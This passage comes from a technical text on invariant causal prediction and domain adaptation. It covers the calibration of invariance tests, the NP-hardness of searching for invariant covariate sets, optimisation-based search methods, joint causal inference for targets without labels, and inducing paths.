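Patel measured the effect of strong interventions on five test designs. The simulated data had ten covariates, five domains and a sample size of 2,000, and each intervention raised or lowered the mean of a covariate by 2. The equation for Y was linear, nonlinear but unbounded, or levelled off at high and low values. Patel ran each test on the true parents of Y, which are invariant by construction, so every rejection was false. Patel set the nominal level at 0.05 and used 150 runs to estimate each false rejection rate and 100 to estimate each power.

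| Test design | False rejections: linear | Unbounded | Levelling off | Power: some parents missing | Power: parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by predicted value | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, groups by covariates, local adjustment | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
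| Flexible regression, groups by covariates (chosen) | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The first design fits one regression to the pooled data, groups points with similar predicted values, and compares residuals between domains within each group. Two points can have the same predicted value but very different covariates, so the grouping does not remove covariate differences between domains. When the equation was linear, the test rejected the true parents about half the time.

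The generalised covariance measure wrongly rejected conditional independence in every run for two of the equations and in 97% of runs for the third. Patel attributes this to the interventions, which separate the domains so well that the covariates almost determine the domain label, making p(x) hard to estimate. But reducing the penalty in the regressions by a factor of 10,000 lowered the false rejection rate from 1.000 to 0.133. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from excessive penalties, so the rate of 1.000 is a poor guide to how the measure performs with well-tuned regressions.

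The test Patel chose fits a more flexible regression and groups points by the covariates themselves. Within each group, it compares the residuals between domains, then shuffles the domain labels many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Its false rejection rates were 0.067, 0.060 and 0.087. With 150 runs, the standard error is about 0.018, so the first two are compatible with 0.05, but the third is probably too high. Patel calls the test approximately calibrated.

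Grouping reduces the test's power. The chosen test always rejected sets that lacked some of the parents, but it rejected only 28% of the sets that contained all the parents and one descendant of Y. Patel accepts this because the search for the smallest invariant set tries smaller sets first and stops at the parents. A search for the best predictor could still select a set with a descendant, because adding one usually lowers the source error. The version without groups may be better for that search. It rejected 86% of the sets with all the parents and one descendant, although it also falsely rejected the parents in 16% of runs when the equation for Y levelled off.

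## The computational cost of the search

Even with a perfect test of invariance, we would still have to decide which sets to test. There are 2^d subsets of d covariates, or about 34 million for 25 covariates. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that exhaustive methods took over half an hour with 25 covariates. Each additional covariate doubles the number of subsets, so at the same speed 40 covariates would take nearly two years.

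### Why covariates cannot be tested one at a time

A set of covariates can be invariant even when none of its members is invariant alone, so testing each covariate separately, which would take only d tests, can miss it. Suppose Y = X_1 + X_2 + noise, where both covariates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5 in one source domain and −0.5 in the other. The regression of Y on X_1 alone has a slope of 1.5 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second, and the same is true of X_2, so neither covariate is invariant alone. The regression on both covariates has slopes of 1 in both domains.

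The opposite can also happen. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which X_1 has variance 0.5, Y is X_1 plus noise of variance 0.5, and X_2 is sY plus noise of variance 1. The slope s is 0.5 in domain 1 and 2 in domain 2. In this paper, a set of variables is invariant if its linear regression coefficients are the same in both domains, which is a weaker requirement than an invariant P(Y | X_S).

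By this definition the empty set is trivially invariant, and so is {X_1}, with a slope of 1. The slope of Y on X_2 is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 for both values of s, so {X_2} is invariant too. But the regression on both covariates differs between domains. It is 0.89X_1 + 0.22X_2 in domain 1 and 0.33X_1 + 0.33X_2 in domain 2. A greedy search that adds one covariate at a time would therefore stop at whichever it picked first. It could not use the source error to choose between them, because that error averages 0.5 for either covariate. In a target domain with s = −2, the error is still 0.5 with X_1 but 3.4 with X_2.

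Comparing the errors between domains would show that X_2 is not invariant, since its error is 0.8 in domain 1 and 0.2 in domain 2. A stricter definition of invariance therefore resolves this example but does not make the search easy in general.

### Finding an invariant set is NP-hard

Gu and colleagues reduce the task to a yes-or-no question. There are two domains, and for each domain e we know exactly the covariance matrix Σ_e of the covariates and the vector u_e of their covariances with Y. The regression on a set S then has the coefficients

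β_{e,S} = (Σ_{e,S})⁻¹ u_{e,S},

where the subscript S keeps only the entries for the covariates in S. Is there a non-empty S for which β_{1,S} and β_{2,S} are equal and not zero?

There is no sampling error here, and checking a proposed set takes only two small regressions, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the set. Gu and colleagues prove that the question is *NP-hard*. If an algorithm could always answer it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, then every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, would also be in P, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

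The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem, into a search for an invariant set. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "v_1 or not v_2 or v_5", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The three variables in a clause have eight combinations of values, of which seven satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one covariate for each satisfying combination in each clause. They then add a single extra covariate, so a formula with k clauses becomes a regression problem with 7k + 1 covariates.

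In domain 1, the covariates are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with Y. Every coefficient is therefore 1 whichever set we choose, so a set is invariant only if all its coefficients are also 1 in domain 2. In domain 2, two covariates are correlated if their combinations conflict, either because they are alternatives for the same clause or because they give some variable opposite values. Gu and colleagues choose the remaining covariances so that the coefficients all equal 1 only when the set contains the extra covariate, exactly k others, and no conflicting pair. Such a set selects one satisfying combination for each clause without contradiction, so it solves the formula. Every solution of the formula also gives an invariant set.

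All the non-empty invariant sets in this construction have k + 1 members. Testing every smaller set would give no information about whether an invariant set of size k + 1 exists, so no greedy search can be reliable on all problems.

The search is hard even when the domains differ enough to leave at most one non-empty invariant set. Gu and colleagues show this with a translation from formulas to regression problems that preserves the number of solutions, so a formula with at most one solution gives a problem with at most one non-empty invariant set. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is still hard, although the proof of this uses a randomised translation. The search also remains hard if we require the whole conditional distribution to be invariant, or if each covariate is correlated with only a few others.

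Approximate solutions are also hard to find. The correct coefficients in the construction are all 0 or 1, so rounding a good enough estimate would give the exact solution. Therefore, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative squared prediction error below 1/(20d) whenever an invariant set exists, where d is the number of covariates. A refined construction raises this limit to d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, which falls arbitrarily slowly as d grows. More data would not help, because the problem already assumes exact covariances. Choosing the best small set of predictors in ordinary regression is also NP-hard, but the Lasso can still predict reasonably well in that setting, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

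### What the hardness result rests on

The theorem rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ, which is still a conjecture, as Gu and colleagues note. The theorem is also about the worst case. Its covariance matrices encode logical formulas, and nothing suggests that covariance matrices from blood measurements or household surveys resemble them.

NP-hardness also does not imply that the search takes exponential time, since some running times lie between polynomial and exponential. The theorem therefore does not rule out a search that always takes far fewer than 2^d steps.

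### Screening and a limited search budget

The simplest way to shorten the search is to screen out most covariates beforehand, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues and Pfister and colleagues did in narrowing thousands of genes or other covariates to ten. The search cannot recover a covariate that screening removes. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, screening kept ten covariates for invariant causal prediction. When there were 30 covariates to start with, the response had 12 causes, so the procedure could not have found them all even with perfect tests. Screening by predictive strength also tends to keep covariates that are unstable effects of the response.

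Gu and colleagues keep all the covariates but examine only small sets, with at most k members. Their estimator minimises

(1/2m) Σ_e E_e[(Y − β·X)²] + γ Σ_j w_k(j) |β_j|,

where m is the number of source domains and E_e is the average in domain e. The first term is the ordinary least-squares error. The second is a Lasso penalty with a separate weight for each covariate:

w_k(j)² = the minimum, over sets S that contain j and have at most k members, of (1/m) Σ_e E_e[(β_{e,S}·X − β_S·X)²].

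Here β_S is the pooled regression on S, so the weight measures how much the predictions from S differ between domains. A covariate avoids the penalty if it belongs to at least one small set whose regression is stable.

In the example with two correlated causes, a budget of k = 1 gives each cause a weight of 0.5. The penalty shrinks both coefficients from 1 to 1 − γ/2 and removes both causes once γ reaches 2. With k = 2, both weights are zero, and the estimator finds the correct coefficients for any γ.

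Gu and colleagues prove that a large γ recovers the coefficients of the desired invariant set under two conditions. Every member of the set must belong to some invariant set with at most k members, and adding any covariate correlated with the remaining noise must make the coefficients differ between domains. Their example with s = 0.5 and s = 2 violates the second condition. Both weights are zero, so the estimator always returns the pooled regression, 0.67X_1 + 0.27X_2, which is not invariant.

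The number of small sets grows roughly as d^k. Gu and colleagues used k = 2 in an application to share prices with 199 covariates, which reduced the number of sets from 2^199 to 19,900. If k is at least the size of the desired set, the first condition always holds, but when that set is large, the search requires the heavy computation that limiting k was meant to avoid. A smaller γ gives a compromise between the pooled and invariant regressions, which may predict better if the target domain resembles the source domains.

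### Negative-weight robust optimisation

Wang and colleagues avoid subsets altogether. Let R_e(b) be the mean squared error in domain e when we predict with coefficients b. Their method, *NegDRO*, minimises

max_e R_e(b) + γm [max_e R_e(b) − average_e R_e(b)].

With γ = 0, this minimises the largest error in any source domain. As γ grows, the objective penalises differences between the domains' errors more heavily, until only predictors with the same error in every domain remain. The name comes from an equivalent form of the objective, a worst-case weighted sum of the errors in which weights may be as low as −γ.

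Objectives with negative weights usually have many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every point where the gradient vanishes is close to the causal coefficients when γ is large. The running time is then polynomial in the number of covariates. The method also allows latent confounders, because it requires equal errors rather than an invariant regression.

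This approach requires a much narrower model. All relations must be linear with fixed coefficients, and domains may differ only through random amounts added to the covariates. This excludes the example of Gu and colleagues, where the effect of Y on X_2 changes. The added amounts must also be larger, on a weighted average, in one group of domains than in another, and this must hold in every direction. Three domains that each perturb a different one of three covariates do not satisfy this condition, but adding an unperturbed domain is enough. The condition fails if there is a covariate that no source domain perturbs, such as X_2 in the mouse example. A predictor should keep covariates of this kind.

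### Optimising over sets

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the separate tests with a single objective:

Σ_e E_e[(Y − β·X)²] + γ Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[(Y − β·X) X_j])².

The residuals of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every covariate in it. The penalty is therefore zero only if β is the best linear predictor from the covariates it uses in every domain. The error term favours the most accurate of these predictors, which prevents the method from defaulting to the empty set. According to Gu and colleagues, for a large enough γ the method keeps the causes of Y and drops any effect of Y that shifts enough between domains, so an effect that does not shift can stay.

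Fan and colleagues' method makes better use of the data than separate tests do. They prove that two domains can be enough and that, under favourable conditions, the estimation error shrinks as fast as in ordinary linear regression. But the method does not shorten the search. The penalty jumps whenever a coefficient changes from zero to non-zero, so the exact method has to solve a separate quadratic problem for each subset. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) therefore describes it as infeasible for even a moderate number of covariates.

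A faster version replaces the choice to include or exclude each variable with a random switch, whose probability is adjusted by gradient descent. Fan and colleagues ran it in simulations with 70 covariates, but it is not guaranteed to find the minimum. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it rarely selected any variables. They also tested a neural-network method with similar switches on a problem with 11 covariates. Even with shortened training, it ran for more than 1,000 seconds, and it found none of the five causes.

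Bayesian invariant prediction, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also gives each covariate an indicator for whether it is in the set S. It computes the posterior probability of each S under a model in which P(Y | X_S) is the same in every domain. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the exact version enumerates all subsets, and the approximate versions are not guaranteed to find the best one.

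In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that can find the best set and prove it is best without listing every subset. They score a set by how much its regression coefficients and its errors differ between domains. Because the score includes the errors, the method would reject {X_2} in the example of Gu and colleagues. The method minimises the pooled prediction error plus a multiple of this score and a multiple of the number of covariates.

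They write the problem as a *convex mixed-integer programme*, with a variable for each covariate that must be 0 or 1. Letting these variables take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem convex and easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true one. The solver fixes some of the variables and computes this bound for all sets that match those choices. If the bound is no better than the value of the best set found so far, the solver discards all those sets at once. If the solver stops early, the remaining gap between the lower bound and the best set's value shows how far from optimal that set could be.

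The same programme can replace the exhaustive tests of invariant causal prediction. For each covariate, it finds the most invariant set that omits that covariate. If even this set is clearly not invariant across domains, the covariate must be a cause. This takes d optimisations instead of 2^d tests. The programme can also list sets from most to least invariant, which would suit methods that average over several sets, such as stabilised regression.

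In the worst case, the solver may still have to examine exponentially many combinations. Zhang and colleagues ran it on problems with 10 to 50 covariates, with a limit of 180 seconds, and its running time rose rapidly with the number of covariates. For larger problems they used a greedy heuristic, which adds or removes one covariate at a time as long as the objective falls. On problems with up to 50 covariates, the heuristic was much faster than the solver and its estimates were essentially as accurate. They also ran the heuristic with up to 100 covariates in ten domains of 500 points each. Below 50 covariates, it was faster than all seven competing methods, including exhaustive searches that took more than ten seconds even after screening had reduced the covariates to 10 or 15.

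The simulated problems were evidently much easier than the worst case. New datasets may be harder, but users can pass the heuristic's answer to the exact solver, which either improves it or bounds its distance from the optimum.

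## Finding a separating set when the target domain has no labels

The searches described so far compare the response between source domains and assume that whatever is invariant there is also invariant in the target domain. Magliacane, in *Causality-inspired ML*, calls this a strong assumption and gives a counterexample. Unsupervised adaptation allows an alternative, because the target domain's covariates are available and show part of what has shifted.

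Let C_1 be 0 in the source domains and 1 in the target domain. We need a set S for which Y is independent of C_1 given X_S. We cannot test this independence, because every value of Y is missing when C_1 = 1. Magliacane and colleagues therefore infer it from other independences that we can test.

In the mouse example with X_1 → Y → X_3, suppose that two laboratories supply untreated mice. They feed their mice differently, so the mean of X_1 is 0 in one laboratory and 1 in the other, but nothing else differs. They also give some mice the drug, which raises X_1 by 2 and adds 3 to X_3, and they measure only X_1 and X_3 in these mice. We want to predict Y for the treated mice.

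A search over the untreated mice would choose {X_1, X_3}. This set passes every invariance test when the laboratories differ only in X_1, but the error of predictions made from it rises from 0.20 to 5.96 for treated mice. Data from more laboratories would not help if none of them did anything to X_3. According to Kostin and colleagues, this problem is general because the available source domains typically do not determine which sets are invariant in the target domain.

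At any given X_1, X_3 is on average 3 higher in treated mice than in untreated mice. The drug could have caused this by acting on X_3 itself, or by acting on Y, which then raised X_3. To decide between these explanations, we need an assumption about where the drug acts and some evidence about how the three measurements are connected.

### Joint causal inference

Mooij and colleagues call their framework for pooled data *joint causal inference*. It distinguishes *system variables*, here X_1, Y and X_3, from *context variables*, which describe the circumstances of each measurement. The example has two context variables, the drug C_1 and the laboratory C_2. Merging them into a single domain variable with four values would usually lose information. C_2 still varies when C_1 is 0, so we can study the effects of C_2 on all three measurements.

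Pooling the data also adds information. Within one laboratory, X_1 and X_3 are independent given Y. This independence is consistent with the true graph, but also with X_1 ← Y → X_3 and X_1 ← Y ← X_3. The dependence between laboratory and X_1 appears only in the pooled data, and it determines the direction of the arrows.

The framework also covers invariant causal prediction. The original guarantee for this method required that no latent variable confounds Y with its causes. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness and with unlimited data, the method's output contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, even with latent confounders or feedback loops.

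The general framework of Mooij and colleagues can handle variables that are missing in some contexts, as Y is here, only by assuming that the distribution in every context is faithful to the same graph. That assumption rules out experiments that set a variable to a chosen value. If an experimenter fixed X_3 in the treated mice, X_3 would no longer depend on Y among them, although the graph has an arrow from Y to X_3. Magliacane and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one.

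### The assumptions and whether we can check them

Three of the assumptions concern the context variables:

- *Exogeneity*: no system variable causes a context variable.
- *Randomisation*: no latent variable confounds a context variable with a system variable.
- *Genericity*: all the context variables depend on one another through common causes, and none causes another.

The other assumptions concern the response and the pooled data as a whole:

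- The pooled distribution has the Markov property and is faithful to the causal graph.
- Every conditional independence that involves Y and holds in the source data also holds in the target data.
- C_1 does not act directly on Y.

Exogeneity is the crucial assumption about the context variables, and Magliacane and colleagues say that some applications can drop the other two assumptions. We usually judge exogeneity from the order of events. It is safe to assume for age, or for a treatment that precedes all the measurements. It fails if a doctor chooses the treatment after examining the patient and the system variables include the examination results.

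The randomisation assumption depends on both how the experimenters assigned the contexts and what they recorded. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a coin toss decides whether each plant gets sugar dissolved in water or nothing. If the data record only the sugar, an analyst who assumes randomisation will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The coin toss was fair, but the plants that got sugar also got water, which was not recorded. The analyst could avoid the mistake by treating the sugar column as a label for the whole treatment.

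We can check genericity by looking for independences among the context variables, since we know all their values. In the mouse example, genericity fails if both laboratories treat exactly the same share of their mice. It holds if one group is untreated and each other group receives a single treatment, because knowing that a mouse received one treatment rules out the others.

The assumption that independences in the source data also hold in the target data allows the target domain to have additional independences, such as those that arise when an experimenter fixes X_3, but no new dependences. It would fail, for example, if X_3 responded to Y only in mice that received the drug. We cannot check this without the missing values of Y. Magliacane and colleagues defend the assumption for single-gene knockouts, which should leave the mechanisms in the rest of the system unchanged.

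We cannot test directly whether C_1 acts on Y either, but Magliacane and colleagues note that the data sometimes rule this out. Suppose we also measure X_2, the second effect of Y, which the drug does not act on. The distribution of X_2 given X_1 is then the same in treated and untreated mice. If the drug acted directly on Y, the change in Y would show up in X_2, unless effects cancelled exactly, which faithfulness excludes. The argument works whenever an effect of Y is independent of C_1 given some set that contains neither Y nor any of its effects.

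A conference reviewer of Magliacane and colleagues' paper objected that the last two assumptions seem to assume away most of the problem. The reviewer could not imagine anyone who knew enough about a system to justify them and still needed domain adaptation. Gene knockouts partially answer this objection, because a biologist can know which gene an experiment disables without knowing how the other genes affect one another. The objection is stronger for hospitals or states, which may differ in many ways at once. Another reviewer asked how to assess the assumptions about context variables. For exogeneity and randomisation, this relies mainly on background knowledge.

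### Carrying independences over to the joint graph

The tests that involve Y use only source data, but we want to draw conclusions about the graph for all the data. Magliacane and colleagues prove a proposition that connects the two. Take any sets of variables A, B and S that together include Y but not C_1. Then

A and B are independent given S in the source data

exactly when

S and C_1 together d-separate A and B in the joint graph.

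Suppose first that A and B are independent given S in the source data. By assumption, they are also independent given S in the target data. This covers both values of C_1, so A and B are independent given S and C_1. Faithfulness then implies that S and C_1 d-separate A and B.

If A and B are dependent given S in the source data, they are dependent given S for at least one value of C_1, and therefore dependent given S and C_1. By the Markov property, S and C_1 then do not d-separate A and B.

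We want to establish that Y is independent of C_1 given X_S. The proposition does not apply to independences that involve both Y and C_1, so we have to derive this one from the graph.

### Proving that {X_1} separates

Magliacane and colleagues work through an example with the same variables as ours. Among the untreated mice, we find three results:

1. Y depends on the laboratory C_2.
2. Y is independent of C_2 given X_1.
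3. X_3 is independent of C_2 given Y.

No other information about the untreated mice is needed. The proof first shows how C_2, X_1 and Y are connected, then where X_3 belongs, and finally how C_1 can reach Y.

C_2 must affect X_1. If C_2 and X_1 were independent, the second result would imply that C_2 was also independent of Y, which contradicts the first result. So C_2 and X_1 are dependent, and by exogeneity and randomisation, this can only be because C_2 affects X_1.

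X_1 must also be connected to Y, because otherwise C_2 would have no influence on Y that conditioning on X_1 could block. If the connection were X_1 ← Y or X_1 ↔ Y, X_1 would be a collider between C_2 and Y, and conditioning on it would make C_2 and Y dependent. That would contradict the second result, so X_1 causes Y without a latent confounder. The argument is the same as for the ban on violent games, with the laboratory in place of the ban.

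The third result limits which arrows can point into X_3. If X_3 were a cause of Y, Y would be a collider on the path C_2 → X_1 → Y ← X_3, and conditioning on Y would make X_3 depend on the laboratory, which the third result rules out. If X_3 were a cause of X_1, conditioning on Y would have the same effect, because Y is a descendant of the collider X_1. A latent confounder between X_3 and either Y or X_1 is ruled out for the same reason. An arrow from X_1 or C_2 to X_3 would create a path from C_2 to X_3 that Y does not block. Only Y and C_1 can therefore have arrows into X_3.

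We assume that C_1 does not act directly on Y. It can reach Y through X_1, either by a direct link to X_1 or through its dependence on C_2, and conditioning on X_1 blocks both paths. The path C_1 → X_3 ← Y is blocked as long as we do not condition on X_3. So {X_1} is a separating set, even though nobody has measured Y in a treated mouse.

The three results do not determine the whole graph. Each of the arrows C_1 → X_1, C_1 → X_3 and Y → X_3 may be present or absent, which leaves eight possible graphs. In all eight, {X_1} separates Y from C_1, so we don't need to know which graph is correct.

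Whether {X_1, X_3} separates depends on the arrows into X_3. In the source data, X_3 depends on the laboratory, but not once we know Y, so Y affects X_3. The covariates of the treated mice show that X_3 also depends on the drug given X_1. In the remaining graphs, this is possible only if the drug acts on X_3, so {X_1, X_3} does not separate. If the drug had not acted on X_3, X_3 would have been independent of it given X_1. We could then have proved that {X_1, X_3} was separating and used it, with an error of 0.20.

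The approach looks for a set of variables that d-separates Y from E, and does not need to find the parents of Y. This matters when there are latent confounders, because the parents may be the wrong covariates. In the graph E → X_1 → X_2 → Y with a latent confounder X_2 ↔ Y, the only parent of Y is X_2, and conditioning on it opens a path from E to Y through the confounder. Conditioning on the indirect cause X_1 instead separates Y from E. Magliacane concludes from a similar example that knowing all the parents does not necessarily help with transfer.

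### The algorithm

Working out such proofs by hand is impractical for every possible pattern of results, so Magliacane and colleagues use a logic solver. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Rank all subsets of the covariates by their source error. The subsets may also include context variables other than C_1.
2. Test conditional independences. Use the pooled data for those that do not involve Y, and only the source data for those that do.
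3. Starting with the best subset, ask the solver whether the test results and the assumptions imply that the subset separates Y from C_1. If the solver proves this, fit a regression on that subset to the source data and use it in the target domain. If it disproves it or can do neither, go on to the next subset.
4. If the solver cannot prove that any subset separates, make no prediction.

In the mouse example, the solver proves that the first two subsets, {X_1, X_3} and {X_3}, are not separating, then proves that {X_1} is. An undecided subset may still be separating, since different graphs can imply the same testable independences. Magliacane therefore says the method may be too conservative and suggests choosing new experiments to settle the undecided cases. A user who has to make a prediction anyway can use another method, at the risk of a large transfer bias.

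With finite data, some tests will be wrong, and there may be no graph that fits all the results. The solver, which builds on a 2014 method by Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo, gives each result a weight and looks for the graph that minimizes the total weight of the results it violates. The weight is the absolute difference between log p and log α, where p is the test's p-value and α is its significance level. With α = 0.05, a dependence with p = 0.0001 has a weight of 6.2, while an independence has a weight of at most 3.0, reached when p = 1. A strong dependence can therefore outweigh an independence that was found only because the test lacked power.

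To evaluate a subset, the program finds the smallest total violated weight twice, once among graphs in which the subset separates and once among graphs in which it does not. It accepts the subset if the first total is smaller. With real data, "proved" therefore means that the evidence favours separation, possibly by a small margin. Magliacane and colleagues note that the probability of a wrong decision goes to zero as the sample grows, provided that the independence tests are consistent. The impossibility results for such tests show that consistency requires restrictions on the distributions, such as linearity.

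The computation limits the method to small problems. With seven variables, there are 672 possible tests of conditional independence between two variables, and more than a billion acyclic graphs even without latent confounders. Magliacane and colleagues could handle about seven variables on a laptop. One reviewer objected that the examples in their paper had far fewer variables than most practical problems. In later slides, Magliacane put the limit at tens of variables, including context variables. For larger problems, Mooij and colleagues adapted FCI, a faster algorithm that learns part of a graph and allows latent confounders. FCI ignores the strength of dependences, and their version would still need changes to handle the missing values of Y.

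### Experiments with simulated data and mice

Magliacane and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that uses the subset with the lowest source error. Both predicted with Random Forests, which average many decision trees. The independence tests used partial correlations, which assume linear relations.

The simulated data came from 200 random linear models with three system variables, two context variables and up to two latent confounders. Each model had one unperturbed domain and two experimental ones, one of which was the target domain. The main assumption held because C_1 never acted directly on Y.

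With 1,000 data points per domain and large interventions, the method made predictions for 121 of the 200 models. For these, its errors were generally smaller than the baseline's, and its advantage grew with the size of the interventions. When the interventions were weak, it did worse than the baseline because it excluded useful covariates to avoid a small transfer bias. It was also inaccurate with only 100 points per domain. The comparison leaves out the 79 models for which the method made no prediction, so anyone who needs a prediction every time would gain less.

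The real data came from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which studies the effects of disabling, or knocking out, single genes in mice. They covered 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice for each of 13 knockouts. Magliacane and colleagues created 1,000 small datasets, each with three of 16 measurements and two of the knockouts. In each dataset, they hid one measurement for one knockout. The method made no prediction for 170 datasets and did about as well as the baseline on the other 830.

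At least two things could explain why it did no better. The first is low power. With ten mice in one group and 441 in the other, a knockout has to shift a measurement by about 0.9 standard deviations for a test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time. If the tests detect no effect of either knockout, every subset appears to be separating, and the method makes the same choice as the baseline. Low power may also be why the method abstained less often than in the simulation, despite having far less data.

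The second possible reason is that the main assumption was false. A knockout counts as acting directly on Y if its effect does not pass through any of the other variables in the dataset. With only two other measurements, chosen at random, this could easily happen. Magliacane and colleagues say that the assumption becomes weaker as more of the relevant variables are observed, but their solver can handle only a few.

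### A scalable method and its need for labels

Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, avoid the solver by searching only within the Markov blanket of the response Y. They prove that this is sufficient even with latent confounders. In that case, the blanket includes every variable connected to Y by a path on which every intermediate variable is a collider, not just Y's parents, children and the children's other parents.

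Their algorithm, SCTL, first finds the blanket with standard methods that add and remove one variable at a time. If the blanket contains no context variable, SCTL returns the whole blanket. Otherwise, it tests whether Y is independent of the context variables given each subset of the blanket, and returns the passing subset with the lowest source error. Blankets often have ten members or fewer, so there may be only about a thousand subsets to test even if the dataset has many thousands of variables.

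SCTL was much faster than the exhaustive method of Magliacane and colleagues. When Javidian and colleagues ran the exhaustive method on a dataset with 12 variables, it crashed after 72 hours without a result. They applied SCTL to a colorectal cancer dataset with 400,000 variables, which they narrowed to at most 100,000 beforehand, and used gender as the context variable. One version of SCTL selected 80 variables and reached an accuracy of 96.25%, while AdaBoost, a standard classifier that ignores domain shifts, reached 96.87%. Another version, which found the blanket with a different method, selected 167 variables and reached only 88.12%, below their baseline of 91.25%. They had ranked the variables on the complete dataset beforehand, which may have raised all these accuracies.

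In a smaller example, they predicted diabetes in patients aged 50 or over from data on younger patients. Using four symptoms gave a mean squared error of 0.29 in the older group. Using only delayed healing and partial paralysis, which block the paths from age to diabetes in the graph they assumed, reduced the error to 0.22.

However, SCTL does not solve the problem of missing labels. Javidian and colleagues acknowledge that C_1 is constant in the source data, so no algorithm can discover from them that it belongs to the blanket. In the mouse example, the blanket of Y among untreated mice is {X_1, X_3}. It does not contain the laboratory, so SCTL would return the whole set, which has an error of 5.96 for treated mice. With some labelled treated mice, SCTL could find that C_1 belongs to the blanket as another parent of X_3, test the subsets and choose {X_1}. Without such labels, Javidian and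 colleagues suggest learning the blanket with a method for missing data. But Y is missing for every treated mouse, so such a method would still need assumptions about Y in the target domain in place of the solver's.

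## When no invariant subset exists

In the graph E → X_1 → Y with a latent confounder X_1 ↔ Y, no set of covariates separates Y from E, so a better test or a faster search would not help. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, found the exact condition under which no set separates two variables. They needed it to determine when data can distinguish two causal models with hidden variables.

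### Inducing paths

An inducing path between E and Y is a path with two properties:

- Every observed variable on it, apart from E and Y themselves, is a collider.
- Every collider on it, observed or latent, is an *ancestor* of E or Y, meaning a direct or indirect cause of one of them.

If nothing causes E, as we usually assume, every collider has to be an ancestor of Y.

A separating set of observed variables exists exactly when there is no inducing path between E and Y. Under faithfulness, every invariant subset is a separating set, so if there is an inducing path, no subset of the covariates is invariant, including the empty set.

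In the example, let H be the latent confounder. The path E → X_1 ← H → Y is inducing because X_1, the only observed variable between E and Y, is a collider and a cause of Y. Leaving X_1 out of the conditioning set blocks this path but leaves another, E → X_1 → Y, open. The proof shows that every inducing path has an alternative path of this kind.

Suppose there is an inducing path, and take any set S of observed variables. The non-colliders on the path are latent, so S can block it only at a collider. If it does, let C be the first blocked collider on the way from E. The path is open as far as C, and because C is an ancestor of Y, a chain of arrows leads from C to Y. S contains neither C nor any descendant of C, since otherwise C would not block the path, so this chain is open too. Going from E to C and then along the chain therefore connects E to Y. (If the two parts cross, we switch from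 one to the other at the first crossing.)

Suppose that no set separates E from Y. Then some path between them is open given the set of all observed ancestors of Y. Every collider on this path is in the set or has a descendant in it, and is therefore an ancestor of Y. Every non-collider has an arrow leading out of it along the path. Following the arrows from there leads to Y or a collider, so every non-collider is also an ancestor of Y. An observed non-collider would be in the set and would block the path. All the non-colliders must therefore be latent, which makes the path inducing.

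### Checking a single set

The second half of the proof uses only one set, the observed ancestors of Y. If this set does not separate Y from E, no other set of observed variables does. Anyone who knows the graph can therefore determine whether an invariant subset exists with one check instead of 2^d. If E has causes, the set must also include the observed ancestors of E.

van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor (2018), in *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs*, give an algorithm for this check whose running time is proportional to the number of variables plus the number of arrows. The NP-hardness of searching for invariant sets comes from having to find them in the data without a graph.

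For a small graph, a condition that Richardson and Spirtes proved equivalent in 2002 is easier to apply by hand. Draw each latent confounder as a variable of its own, and then:

1. Keep E, Y and all their ancestors, and delete everything else.
2. Join any two variables that have a child in common.
3. Ignore the directions of the arrows.
4. Look for a route from E to Y that passes through no observed variable.

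Such a route exists exactly when an inducing path exists. In the example, E and H are both parents of X_1, so step 2 joins them, which gives the route E – H – Y.

We can use the ancestors to check whether a separating set exists, but they are seldom the best set for prediction. In the mouse example, the only observed ancestor of Y is X_1, and adding the unshifted effect X_2 halves the error. The ancestors are also not the cheapest set to measure. If some covariates are expensive, we may prefer a *minimal separator*, a separating set that no longer separates if we drop any member. *Finding Minimal d-separators in Linear Time and Applications* (van der Zander and Liśkiewicz, 2020) gives a linear-time algorithm for finding one, and the Python library NetworkX includes a function that does this. When each covariate has a measurement cost, algorithms by van der Zander and colleagues find the cheapest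 separating set in time cubic in the number of variables.

Listing all minimal separators can take much longer, because there may be exponentially many. But *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) found it practical on 500 random, dense graphs with 15 covariates, with a median speedup of about 17-fold over trying every set of ancestors.

### The domain acts directly on the response

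The simplest inducing path is the arrow E → Y, which has no intermediate variable to condition on. The food stamps case and label shift are both examples. In the pneumonia case, the graph is E → Y → cough, and conditioning on any set of symptoms fails to make the distribution of the disease invariant.

Magliacane and colleagues have to rule this arrow out, and they think some assumption of this kind is necessary. They write that predicting Y seems generally impossible if we know nothing about where the domain acts or how Y arises in the target domain.

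Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, study a linear example in which the strength of one cause changes:

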